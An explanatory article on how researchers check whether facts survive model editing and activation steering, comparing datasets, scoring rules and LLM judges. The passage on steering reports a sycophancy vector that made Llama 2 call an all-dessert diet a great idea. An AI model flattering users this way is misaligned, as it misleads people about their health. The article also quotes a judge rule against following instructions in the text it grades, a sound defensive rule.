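# Evaluating whether facts survive when language models are edited or steered

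## What does it mean for a fact to survive an edit or a steering vector?

Model editing and activation steering change what a trained language model writes without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Running the model on a prompt produces activations, the temporary numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network computes the next token. An edit is a change to the weights, or to a memory attached to them, meant to replace one stored fact with another. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model generates text, usually by adding a vector to them.

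Developers edit a model to update a fact, such as who is president. They steer it mostly to change its manner, for instance to make it flatter users less or refuse more readily. In both cases, someone then has to check the facts. Nearly all checks start from what the model writes, which reflects wording, tone and chance as well as facts. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (weights), because both techniques need access to a model's internals. The figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

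### Facts as triples, answers as probabilities

Researchers who study editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). To test a model on the fact, an evaluator turns the subject and relation into a prompt and checks which object the model outputs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give the example "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT reliably completes with "Seattle".

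At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it might assign (with invented numbers) 0.90 to "Paris", 0.03 to "Lyon" and 0.01 to "Rome", with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. An edit that moves the tower to Rome should roughly swap the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome". The target entity is the name the evaluator hopes to find in the answer, which is Rome after this edit, or Paris if the fact was supposed to stay.

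Evaluators write facts as triples, but the network may not store them in that form. Meng and colleagues found that their edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits, though a person would call them one fact.

### How an edit works

The same paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which is based on an experiment about where a model retrieves facts. The researchers ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model often lost the answer, then restored internal states one at a time to see which recovered it. States at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers, had a strong effect, mainly through the feed-forward modules, the part of each layer that processes every token separately.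 ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a module as a store of keys and values. Multiplying W by a key vector k, which represents the subject, gives a value vector v = Wk, which carries what the model associates with that subject. To rewrite an entry, ROME averages the subject's key over several random contexts. It then searches for a value that makes the new object probable without altering the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. Finally, it changes W so that the key yields exactly the new value, while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible.

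MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes thousands of facts at once and spreads each change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). It chooses the W that minimises the sum of the squared errors ‖Wk − v‖² over old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as sharing the aim of storing the new fact while preserving the rest. ROME requires the new pair to be stored exactly, whereas MEMIT tolerates a small error and so can solve for a whole batch in one step. Neither method has a list of the old pairs, so both use a statistic of the keys that ordinary text produces instead. The formula therefore protects other facts only on average, and finding out whether a particular fact survived requires testing.

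### How steering works

A steering vector is a difference between activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes it from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over many pairs to reduce noise. Both prompts in each of its pairs contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that shows the wanted behaviour and the other with the letter that shows its opposite. The direction d is the average activation for the wanted behaviour minus the average for its opposite. During generation, each activation v at the chosen layer becomes v + m·d, where the multiplier m is the steering strength (notation from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation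 Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026).

Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert and asked what it thought. When they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at strength 2, the model called this a great idea. At strength −2, it warned about sugar, calories and fat. Steering changed the model's behaviour, but the flattering reply omits the nutritional facts, so only a direct question could show whether the steered model still gets them right. A test at one strength is also weak evidence about another, because stronger steering degraded the text in these experiments, and Bigelow and colleagues found that a slight change in strength can shift behaviour suddenly.

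Steering seems better suited to changing a model's manner than its facts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that vectors readily shift personality traits, but adding a "Marie Curie" vector does not give the model her biography. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) found that facts stored as steering shifts survive as words the model can say, but the model almost never uses those facts. The division isn't strict, though, since Stoehr, Du and colleagues target a fact directly in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. They try to change a wrong "France" to "Italy" after "Rome is in" by rescaling a few activation vectors, while leaving other tokens unaffected.

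### Three aims, four outcomes

An evaluator may want the target fact to change. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The edited model should say that he plays baseball when given the prompt used for the edit (efficacy) and rewordings of it (paraphrase generalisation). The evaluator will usually also want other facts to stay the same, so the model should still say that Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play basketball. This is called locality, or specificity in many papers. If the model only repeats a word, as in "baseball baseball baseball", it has failed regardless of its other scores.

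Steering for style has a different goal, which is to change how the model writes while keeping every fact. The standard is fact preservation, meaning that if the model gave a correct answer before the intervention, it still gives that answer afterwards, in any correct wording. Behaviour change is a broader term for any difference in what the model writes, including tone, language, length and format, whether or not a fact also changes.

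Suppose that a model, asked where the Eiffel Tower is, used to reply "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." After an intervention it might give any of these replies:

| Reply after the intervention | Fact | Style |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | same | same |
| Oh, you'll adore it! The grand old lady of Paris awaits! | same | new |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | new | same |
| Oh, you'll adore it! The grand old lady of Rome awaits! | new | new |

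An edit to the tower's location should produce the third reply, while steering towards exuberance should produce the second. A program that compares texts word for word would mark the second as the larger change, although the third moves the tower to another country. A search for the word "Paris" does better on this table but would reject "the French capital". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* with "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", two strings that express the same fact. Some replies don't fit the table. "In one of Europe's loveliest cities" is true and exuberant, but it fails the test of fact preservation because it no longer names the city, even if the model would do so when asked again. Scoring rules have to settle such cases, and measuring both columns in one evaluation is a further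 problem.

### Three ways of reading an answer from a model

In ordinary use, a model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so each prompt gets one fixed answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary. If an intervention lowers "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.55 and raises "Rome" to 0.40, greedy decoding still returns Paris, but sampling returns Rome in two runs out of five on average.

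Under teacher forcing, unlike in ordinary use, the evaluator supplies the correct answer along with the question and checks, at each position, whether the model's top prediction matches the correct token, given the correct tokens before it. Liu and colleagues use the question "Where does Mike work?", with the answer "Illinois Institute of Technology". Suppose each word is one token and a model would begin its answer with "Massachusetts". Generating freely, it would name the wrong university. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces the mistake with "Illinois", and the model may well predict "Institute", "of" and "Technology" correctly, scoring three out of four. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies teacher forcing as the usual practice in earlier tests of editing, and follows earlier work in using greedy decoding when models generate freely.

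### The two standard datasets

Most editing results rely on two collections of test facts. One is ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), which Levy, Seo and colleagues built in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) to train systems that find answers in a given sentence. Crowd workers turned relations into question templates, such as "What is x's alma mater?" for "educated at". The 1,192 templates covered 120 relations and yielded over 30 million examples. In 2021, other researchers adapted ZsRE for editing and added an unrelated question, drawn at random, to each record.

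Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, with 21,919 records, for the ROME paper, expressly to tell superficial changes of wording from changes in the underlying fact. Its edits are false on purpose. A model may already have learned a true fact in training: unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on the ZsRE edit questions, so a right answer after an edit is not always the edit's doing. One record from each looks like this:

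| | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the edit | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
| Answer wanted | 1958 (true) | Glasgow (false; really Ankara) |
| Reworded prompt | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Gazi University is headquartered in |
| Prompt whose answer should stay | When did the wave hill walk off end (16 August 1975) | The headquarter of TRT Haber is located in (Ankara) |

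The last row shows the main difference. CounterFact tests neighbours, meaning other subjects that share the original object, because an edit is most likely to affect them unintentionally. It also includes open-ended prompts, such as one about the restaurants around Gazi University's headquarters, where a model that has learned the new fact should write about Glasgow without being asked about it directly.

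### Changed outputs and changed knowledge

Open-ended prompts can reveal that an edit changed little beyond one sentence. Meng and colleagues edited a model in two ways to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, using ROME for one edit and adjusting the attention weights of a late layer for the other. (Attention is the mechanism that carries information between tokens.) Both edited models gave Rome as the tower's location, so an efficacy test alone would have scored the edits equally. But when the prompt was what the Eiffel Tower is, the ROME model described it as the symbol of Rome, while the other model described it as a symbol of France. The ROME model also placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica.

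An edit that passes the usual tests can still fail when the context changes. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to replace Joe Biden as president. The model gave the new name, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the prompt. With a Wikipedia summary of the old answer as the prefix, models edited with PMET and AlphaEdit reverted in 70% and 73% of cases, despite efficacy scores of 95% and 100%. The researchers had selected cases that showed the effect, so these rates do not describe edits in general. The models may also have copied the old answer from the prefix. However, the researchers traced the reversal to particular attention heads in later layers, which they found to encode the old answer. This is some evidence that the original fact was still in the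 model.

For steering, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguished a model's answer from the computation that produced it. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves, then changed the internal record of the current state but not the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of test items, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. A common type of steering vector also produced the intended next state in 64% of items on the first version, but at most 13% of its energy lay in the part of the activations that held the state. The task is artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that later layers might still have translated one change into the other. The results do show that two interventions can produce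 the same answer through quite different changes inside the model.

The opposite mistake is to assume that knowledge is intact because the output hasn't changed. This can happen when the greedy answer is still "Paris" but its probability is only 0.55, or when the control questions are badly chosen. In the ROME paper's tests on GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning (further training on the new fact alone) lowered the score on ZsRE's random unrelated questions only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact's neighbours, it cut the share of cases in which the model still preferred the correct object from 78.1% to 40.4%. An evaluator who saw only the ZsRE figure would have concluded that the model's other facts were intact.

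## How is the target answer scored?

An evaluator who has edited or steered a model needs a rule for scoring its output, and the same reply can pass under one rule and fail under another. A false positive is a pass for a model that would not give the target answer, and a false negative is a fail for a model that would. The rules below run roughly from loosest to strictest, though an LLM judge (a second language model that marks the answers) can be lenient or strict depending on its instructions.

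### Comparing two probabilities

The main CounterFact scores don't require the model to write anything. The evaluator gives the edited model a prompt and reads off two probabilities: P(new), for the object that the edit should install, and P(old), for the object that it should replace. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues build three pairs of scores from them:

| Prompts | Score: share of cases where | Magnitude: average of |
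|---|---|---|
| The prompt used for the edit | P(new) > P(old) (efficacy score, ES) | P(new) − P(old) (EM) |
| Two rewordings of it | P(new) > P(old) (paraphrase score, PS) | P(new) − P(old) (PM) |
| Ten prompts about neighbours | P(old) > P(new) (neighbourhood score, NS) | P(old) − P(new) (NM) |

The inequality flips in the last row because the neighbours' answers should not change. The overall score is the harmonic mean of ES, PS and NS, 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS), which stays low if any one of them is low. For example, the editor KE-CF scored 99.9, 95.8 and 6.9 on GPT-2 XL, which gives an ordinary average of 67.5 but a harmonic mean of 18.1. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still uses ES, PS and NS to evaluate edits to GPT-J.

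Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Asked where the tower is, the edited model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.03, "Paris" 0.02 and "The" 0.5. The edit counts as a success under the efficacy score because 0.03 is larger than 0.02. But the greedy answer starts with "The", and the rest of the sentence might name Rome, Paris or neither. A sampled answer would start with "Rome" about 3% of the time. An edit that raised "Rome" to 0.97 and left "Paris" at 0.02 would get the same score. The efficacy magnitude, which is the difference between the two probabilities, would be 0.01 for the first edit and 0.95 for the second, so it is worth reporting alongside the score.

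A successful edit can also fail the comparison. If "Rome" had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.03, the model would fail even if its greedy answer were "The Eternal City", another name for Rome.

For ZsRE, the same paper requires the new object to be the model's top prediction, which is stricter than requiring it to be more probable than one alternative. The Eiffel Tower edit would fail this test. The paper's efficacy figures for the two datasets therefore measure different things.

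A model can give the expected answer a higher probability than one alternative and still answer the question differently. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 questions from a version of CounterFact to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had a judge check whether its free answers agreed with the dataset. The answers disagreed in 49% of cases, but for 81.2% of those questions the model still passed the two-way comparison, because it gave the dataset's answer a higher probability than the alternative. The questions came from the set used to test locality, but the weakness applies to any comparison of two names, because a third answer may be more probable than both.

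### Fluency and consistency

Two other CounterFact scores use generated text. One of them, the fluency score, measures repetition. The evaluator counts each bigram (two consecutive words) and trigram (three consecutive words), calculates its share f of all the bigrams or trigrams in the text, and computes a separate entropy, −Σ f log₂ f, for bigrams and trigrams. The score is a weighted average of the two entropies. In "baseball baseball baseball baseball", every bigram is the same, so f = 1 and the bigram entropy is 0. A text with four different bigrams, each appearing once, has a bigram entropy of 2.

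The fluency score detects a failure that the probability scores miss. KE-CF had near-perfect efficacy, but its fluency score was 383.0, compared with 626.6 for the unedited model. The fluency score can still miss smaller losses. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning, for 50 facts. The two methods had almost identical fluency scores (621.9 and 621.4), but the volunteers were 1.3 times less likely to find the ROME text more fluent.

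The consistency score measures how closely text about the edited subject resembles text about things that really have the new property. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, a passage about him should resemble passages about people who worked in medicine. The evaluator turns each text into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF), and compares the lists by cosine similarity. ROME raised this score from 31.9 to 41.9 on GPT-2 XL, and constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4. The volunteers also preferred ROME on consistency, by a factor of 1.8. But because word counts ignore word order, "a physician, not a physicist" and "a physicist, not a physician" get the same score, so consistency is better evidence of a text's topic than of what it asserts.

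### Matching token by token

Token match is the fraction of positions in the target at which the model's top prediction is the target's token. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct earlier tokens at each position, so it can still match later tokens after an early mistake.

Take the target "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", again with one token per word, and suppose that the model's own first word would be "Illinois":

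| Text supplied after the question | Top prediction | Correct token | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Illinois | Massachusetts | 0 |
| Massachusetts | Institute | Institute | 1 |
| Massachusetts Institute | of | of | 1 |
| Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology | 1 |

The model scores three out of four, all for completing a familiar name after the evaluator has supplied the only word that distinguishes the two institutes. A second model that would have answered "The Massachusetts Institute of Technology" would also score three out of four, even though its answer is correct, because its first prediction, "The", doesn't match and the other three do.

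Dropping teacher forcing does not by itself solve the problem. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) let the model generate greedily, fix the output to the target's length, and count the positions that match. If the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the wrong answer "Illinois Institute of Technology" still scores three out of four. The correct answer "The Massachusetts Institute of Technology" scores zero, because it is cut to "The Massachusetts Institute of" and every word is one place too late.

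Token match also separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. When Liu and colleagues repeated their check of the unedited Llama model on ZsRE, its free answers agreed with the dataset on only 33% of questions. Its teacher-forced token match was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. Requiring every token to match would remove partial credit and fail "Illinois", but it would also fail the correct answer that begins with "The". When Yang and colleagues scored the same truncated outputs with token match and an LLM judge, the judge's score was never higher.

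### Word overlap

ROUGE, a family of scores first designed for summaries, measures how many words or word sequences a reply shares with a reference text. It gives partial credit, so an evaluator who wants a yes-or-no result also has to choose a threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers detect false statements by language models, includes a wrong answer that gets partial credit and an acceptable one that gets none. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, a model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, but the number is wrong. Asked for one element that a topographic map shows, a model answered "Elevation", which is acceptable but shares no word with the reference, "Relief". In the university example, the wrong answer "Illinois Institute of Technology" shares three of the target's four words, while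 the correct answer "MIT" shares none.

Overlap also depends on how a model formats its answers, which is a serious drawback when the intervention may have changed its style. *The Illusion of Progress* reports accuracy on a set of open questions, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Model and prompt | Correct by ROUGE | Correct by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% |
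| Mistral, with examples | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama, no examples | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama, with examples | 28.1% | 29.2% |

Adding examples raised both models' accuracy as measured by ROUGE but lowered it as measured by the judge. The ROUGE scores probably rose because the examples led the models to give short answers in the same format as the references. A steering vector could similarly appear to add knowledge by making a model's answers shorter, or to destroy it by making them longer.

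Overlap scores are easier to defend when the target is a whole passage, because no model would reproduce it word for word. For such edits, Fang and colleagues report ROUGE, a similar measure called BLEU, and BERTScore, which compares texts through a neural network's representations of their words. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) uses ROUGE, BLEU and an LLM judge to score the explanations that edited models give for medical answers. For short answers, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that two neural scores, including BERTScore, were less accurate than string matching or a GPT-3.5 judge.

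### Looking for the target string

A more direct rule is to let the model write freely and search its reply for the target. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) counts a greedy answer as correct if it contains the exact target text within 16 tokens. This rule correctly handles both earlier examples, rejecting "Illinois Institute of Technology" and accepting "The Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

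Checking whether a reply contains the target string can also pass replies that are nonsense or don't answer the question. Jung and colleagues tested an edit that changes a man's nationality from American to Canadian. After 1,000 edits with a method called WISE, the model replied "Canada Canada Canada Canada Canada", which contains the target. It gave the same reply when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty. Yang and colleagues give subtler cases. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, an edited model replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which contains the target "April 1st" but is nonsense. Asked for the first woman nominated to India's upper house, another replied that Mary Kom was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics, which contains the target name but doesn't answer the question. If an edit says that a program was written in Java, the reply "JavaScript" also passes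 unless the evaluator matches whole words.

Searching for the target string produces false negatives when a model uses another name for the same thing. For the Tudor question, Jung and colleagues list "Henry VII" as the target. One edited model answered that Henry Tudor, who is the same man, founded the dynasty. They mark that answer as correct when they discuss it as an example, but a search for "Henry VII" would reject it.

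A scorer can use a list of aliases to accept different wordings of the correct answer. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) distinguishes three versions of string scoring. Exact matching requires the reply to be identical to the stored answer, alias matching also accepts any listed alias, and fuzzy matching accepts any reply that contains the answer or an alias. This allows correct but wordy replies, but it can also let false ones through. Asked which country's legislation governed the case *Rummel v. Estelle*, a model wrote that the case applied to the state of Louisiana, United States. This was false, but it contained the correct answer, "United States". The researchers inspected such replies by hand and wrote extra rules to deal with them. Alias lists are also never complete. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* describes a matcher that rejected "September 8,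 2010" because its stored answer was "8 September 2010".

Evaluators also need to decide how to score refusals. In another example from Jung and colleagues, a model edited with AlphaEdit replied that it had no information about the man whose nationality they had changed. String search marks this as a failure, just as it would a wrong country. The legal study separates refusals from wrong answers by reporting precision (correct answers divided by questions answered) and recall (correct answers divided by all questions). A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right has a precision of 75% and a recall of 45%. If steering made a model refuse more often, recall could fall while precision stayed the same, and an evaluator with only one accuracy figure could mistake the refusals for lost knowledge.

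### Requiring the whole answer to match

Exact match counts a generated answer as correct only if it is identical to the target. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, since a model seldom produces the whole target string by accident. But it rejects "MIT" when the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and it rejects the full name inside a sentence. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a manual check of models' answers, in which most exact-match failures were variations in form and exact match severely underestimated accuracy.

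The severity of the problem depends on the prompt and the model. When Liu and colleagues checked the unedited Llama model, exact match accepted only 0.5% of the ZsRE answers that a judge had found consistent with the dataset, compared with 35.7% on CounterFact. The difference is probably because CounterFact prompts are unfinished sentences and the natural next words are the answer itself, whereas a question invites a full sentence. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), by contrast, found very few false negatives when it applied exact string matching to text generated by edited models, and argues that the method has perhaps the highest intrinsic validity. The results are compatible because an edit pushes a model towards one particular string, while an unedited chat model can word the same answer in many ways.

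Exact match is close to useless for a model steered for style. The exuberant reply about the grand old lady of Paris would score zero because its wording differs from the reference answer, even though the fact is intact.

### Grading by a second model

An LLM judge reads the question, the target and the reply, and decides whether the reply gives the target answer. In principle this solves both problems with string matching, because a judge can accept "MIT" and reject "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", but the result depends on the judge's instructions.

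Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to accept answers that contain all the important information in the target and nothing that contradicts it. Their example question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. "sasha and malia obama" is correct, while "Malia" alone is incomplete and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" adds a false name. They also told the judge to mark a correct answer as incorrect if the model repeats it over and over. This rule makes sense for testing whether an edited model is fit to use, but it makes a score for facts depend partly on fluency. Jung and colleagues told their judge to check only whether the answer semantically matches the target. Their prompt does not mention repetition, so "Canada Canada Canada" might pass under it but would fail under Yang and colleagues' prompt. Two papers that report judge accuracy may therefore use different rules.

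Good instructions settle borderline cases in advance. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tells its judge that an incidental appearance of the target string is not enough, and that "the Indian subcontinent" counts as India in one record. It also forbids the judge to look up outside facts or follow instructions in the text being evaluated. The ban on outside facts would matter even more for CounterFact's false edits, because a judge relying on its own knowledge might fail a successfully edited model for saying that Gazi University's headquarters are in Glasgow.

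The judge also needs to read enough of the reply. *EtCon* (2025) gives the judge everything the model writes before it stops. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a model that gives the new answer and then retracts it in favour of the old one. A judge that saw only the first few words would have marked the answer correct. But according to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), most editing targets have fewer than five tokens, while common test set-ups let the model write up to 512, and having a judge compare texts of such different lengths introduces significant bias.

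Some researchers replace the binary verdict with a scale. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* has its judge write a short rationale and then give a mark from 0 to 5, choosing the lower mark when in doubt. The retracted answer gets 0, and a reply that completes the first step of a two-step question but then goes off track gets 3. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, sort answers into exact, partial and wrong. Scales keep information that a binary rule discards, but averaging can lose it again. A mean of 3 out of 5 could come from a model that scores 3 on every question, or from one that scores 5 on 60% of questions and 0 on the rest.

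A model used as a judge makes mistakes, so evaluators should check its scores against people's. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 sometimes made errors that no human would. Newer judges appear far more reliable on short answers. *SAKE* (2025), which edits what audio-language models know about sounds, compared GPT-5 mini with human markers on 210 samples for correctness and 210 for consistency with the unedited model. The judge and the humans agreed on all but three samples for correctness (98.57%) and all but five for consistency (97.62%). That result applies only to one judge with one prompt on one kind of answer, so a study that changes any of these needs its own check.

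Judges also cost money, so some researchers use them only when simpler rules can't settle the score. *SAKE* automatically accepts exact matches and rejects empty replies. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a test in which models must list every member of a set, first matches items by rule and sends only the unmatched ones to a judge, which must answer "false" if unsure. It credits each correct item only once, so a model can't score twice by giving both a name and its abbreviation.

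Scoring with a judge instead of string search can change results by several percentage points. For their editing method, Jung and colleagues report 83.0% success on the edit prompts by string search and 77.5% by their judge. The gap is a net difference, because a judge can also accept correct answers that string search misses.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it needs | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
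|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two probabilities | Probabilities of the new and old names | "Rome" at 0.03 beats "Paris" at 0.02, but the model begins with "The" | The model answers "The Eternal City" while "Paris" stays just ahead of "Rome" |
| Token match under teacher forcing | Target text and the top prediction at each position | "Illinois" for "Massachusetts" still earns three out of four | "The Massachusetts Institute of Technology" loses a quarter of the marks |
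| Word overlap (ROUGE) | Reply, reference text and a threshold | "23 episodes" for "24 episodes" | "Elevation" for "Relief" |
| Presence of the target string | Reply and target | "Canada Canada Canada" | "Henry Tudor" for "Henry VII" |
| Presence of the target or an alias | Reply, target and a list of other names | "Louisiana, United States" for "United States" | "September 8, 2010" when the list has only "8 September 2010" |
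| Exact match | Reply and target | Rare, unless the evaluator cuts off a later retraction | "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" |
| LLM judge | Question, target, reply, a second model and its instructions | An error that the judge overlooks in a long reply | A correct but repeated answer, if the instructions penalise repetition |

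## How much editing success survives ordinary text generation?

Editing methods often score close to 100% for efficacy in the papers that introduce them. To measure how much of that success depends on the test, Yang and colleagues gave the same edited models the usual test and one closer to ordinary use, in which a model generates its own answer, including where it ends. On a new set of real questions, average efficacy was 95.6% in the usual test and 38.9% in the realistic one.

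### The same edits under two tests

The new dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three collections: Natural Questions (Google searches), TriviaQA (from trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short, difficult factual questions). One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the target answer "Horacio Coppola". To test whether an edit generalises to paraphrases, the researchers had GPT-4 reword this as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Because the targets are true, a model may already give the right answer before editing. The researchers therefore tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model.

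They tried six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, going back to the original model before each edit. Two of the methods were MEMIT and a corrected version of ROME. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer, and MEND trains a second network to predict a suitable weight change. GRACE and WISE store edits in a memory attached to the model. The two tests differed in four ways:

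| Part of the test | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | An instruction to answer, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Greedy decoding from the model's own words |
| End of the output | At the target's length | At a full stop, line break or end-of-text marker |
| Score | Token match | LLM judge |

The choice of questions explains little of the gap. Average efficacy on ZsRE was also 95.6% in the usual test, but fell to 43.8% in the realistic test. On CounterFact, it fell from 96.5% to 55.7%. The 38.5% in the paper's abstract is the QAEdit figure for Llama-2-7b-chat alone. Paraphrase generalisation on QAEdit fell from 77.9% to 35.1%.

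Methods that score about the same on the usual test can also differ widely on the realistic one. With Llama-3-8b on QAEdit, GRACE scored 99.9% and ROME 98.7% on the usual test. On the realistic test, GRACE scored 1.8% and ROME 69.1%.

### Most of the loss comes after the answer

To find out which of the four differences mattered, Yang and colleagues varied them separately on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. In this table of ROME's efficacy, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

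| Test | Question alone | With an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, target length, token match | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| The model generates its own answer | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| A judge replaces token match | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| The model stops by itself | 47.8% | 55.6% |

When the prompt contained only the question, switching to free generation lowered ROME's score by less than two points, and using the judge lowered it by about one more. Letting the model decide when to stop then halved the score. The edited model could nearly always name the right entity, but it often kept generating text that made the answer wrong. Other methods lost even more at this last step. FT-M fell from 100% to 20.2%, and WISE fell from 70.0% to 4.6%.

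The instruction was only "Please answer the question", with "Q:" and "A:" marking the question and answer. It lowers ROME's first three scores, probably because the prompt no longer matches the one used for the edit. It raises the last score because it makes the model more likely to stop after answering. Free generation also lowers scores more when the instruction is present. ROME loses 7.9 points, and GRACE drops from 41.2% to 3.6%. Teacher forcing therefore distorts the results more than ROME's first column suggests. It also limits the output to the target's length, so the evaluator cannot detect later errors.

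The size of the final drop is less certain than its direction. ROME scored 69.1% on the full dataset and 55.6% here with what appear to be the same settings, a gap too wide for the random choice of 3,000 questions to explain. Some of the drop may also come from the model rather than the edit. Llama-3-8b appears to be the base version, without chat training, and such models often keep writing after they have answered. The experiment has no baseline for how often the unedited model gives a correct answer and then spoils it, because that model got every test question wrong.

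### A failed fact or a failed behaviour?

Yang and colleagues found three problems in the text that edited models generate after the right answer: repetition, irrelevant information and incorrect information. One edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over when asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. Nothing in that reply is false, but the model can't give the fact it has in a normal answer, so this is a failure of behaviour. The reply that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd" is closer to a failed fact, because it adds a false claim about the date in question.

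The judge rejects repetition as well as contradiction, so its verdict does not separate these cases. A passing verdict roughly means that the reply is coherent and uses the fact correctly, not just that it contains the word. ROME's 47.8% is therefore not the share of facts that the edits installed. An evaluator who ignored everything after the answer would report 95.4% for the same edits, and the paper doesn't say how much of that gap comes from repetition and how much from errors.

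The repetition may come from the editing objective, which typically raises the probability of the target but doesn't cover the text that follows. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that after ROME edits, the first token of the new answer had a probability above 99%, compared with around 60% for facts learned in training. An edit can also tie the answer too closely to the subject. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* used prompts that mentioned the edited subject but asked about a different relation. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preferred the edit's answer to the correct one in 73% of cases, against 2% before editing. A model that favors one answer this strongly might well repeat it while the subject is still in the text, though neither study tested this directly.

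The same paper shows how to score factuality and fluency separately. Each of its questions requires two facts, one of them edited. For example, if an edit makes someone Canadian, the question might ask who leads the government of that person's country. The researchers put these questions to chat models in the normal chat format, and a judge rated each reply for factuality and fluency, with the ratings converted to a scale of 0 to 100. After editing with ROME, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55.0 for factuality and 77.4 for fluency, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 and 90.2. Both models scored above 97 for fluency before editing, so the edits lowered fluency by about 20 points in Llama and 8 in Qwen.

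Free generation helped the edited models on these questions. The usual test checks for the final answer immediately after the question, but a chat model can state the edited fact first and reason from it. The ROME-edited Qwen model did so in 81.3% of its correct replies. Most of its replies got either full marks for factuality (56.7%) or zero (24.2%). These models may also have an advantage over those in the QAEdit experiments, because chat training teaches a model to stop after answering.

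### Judging a long reply against a short target

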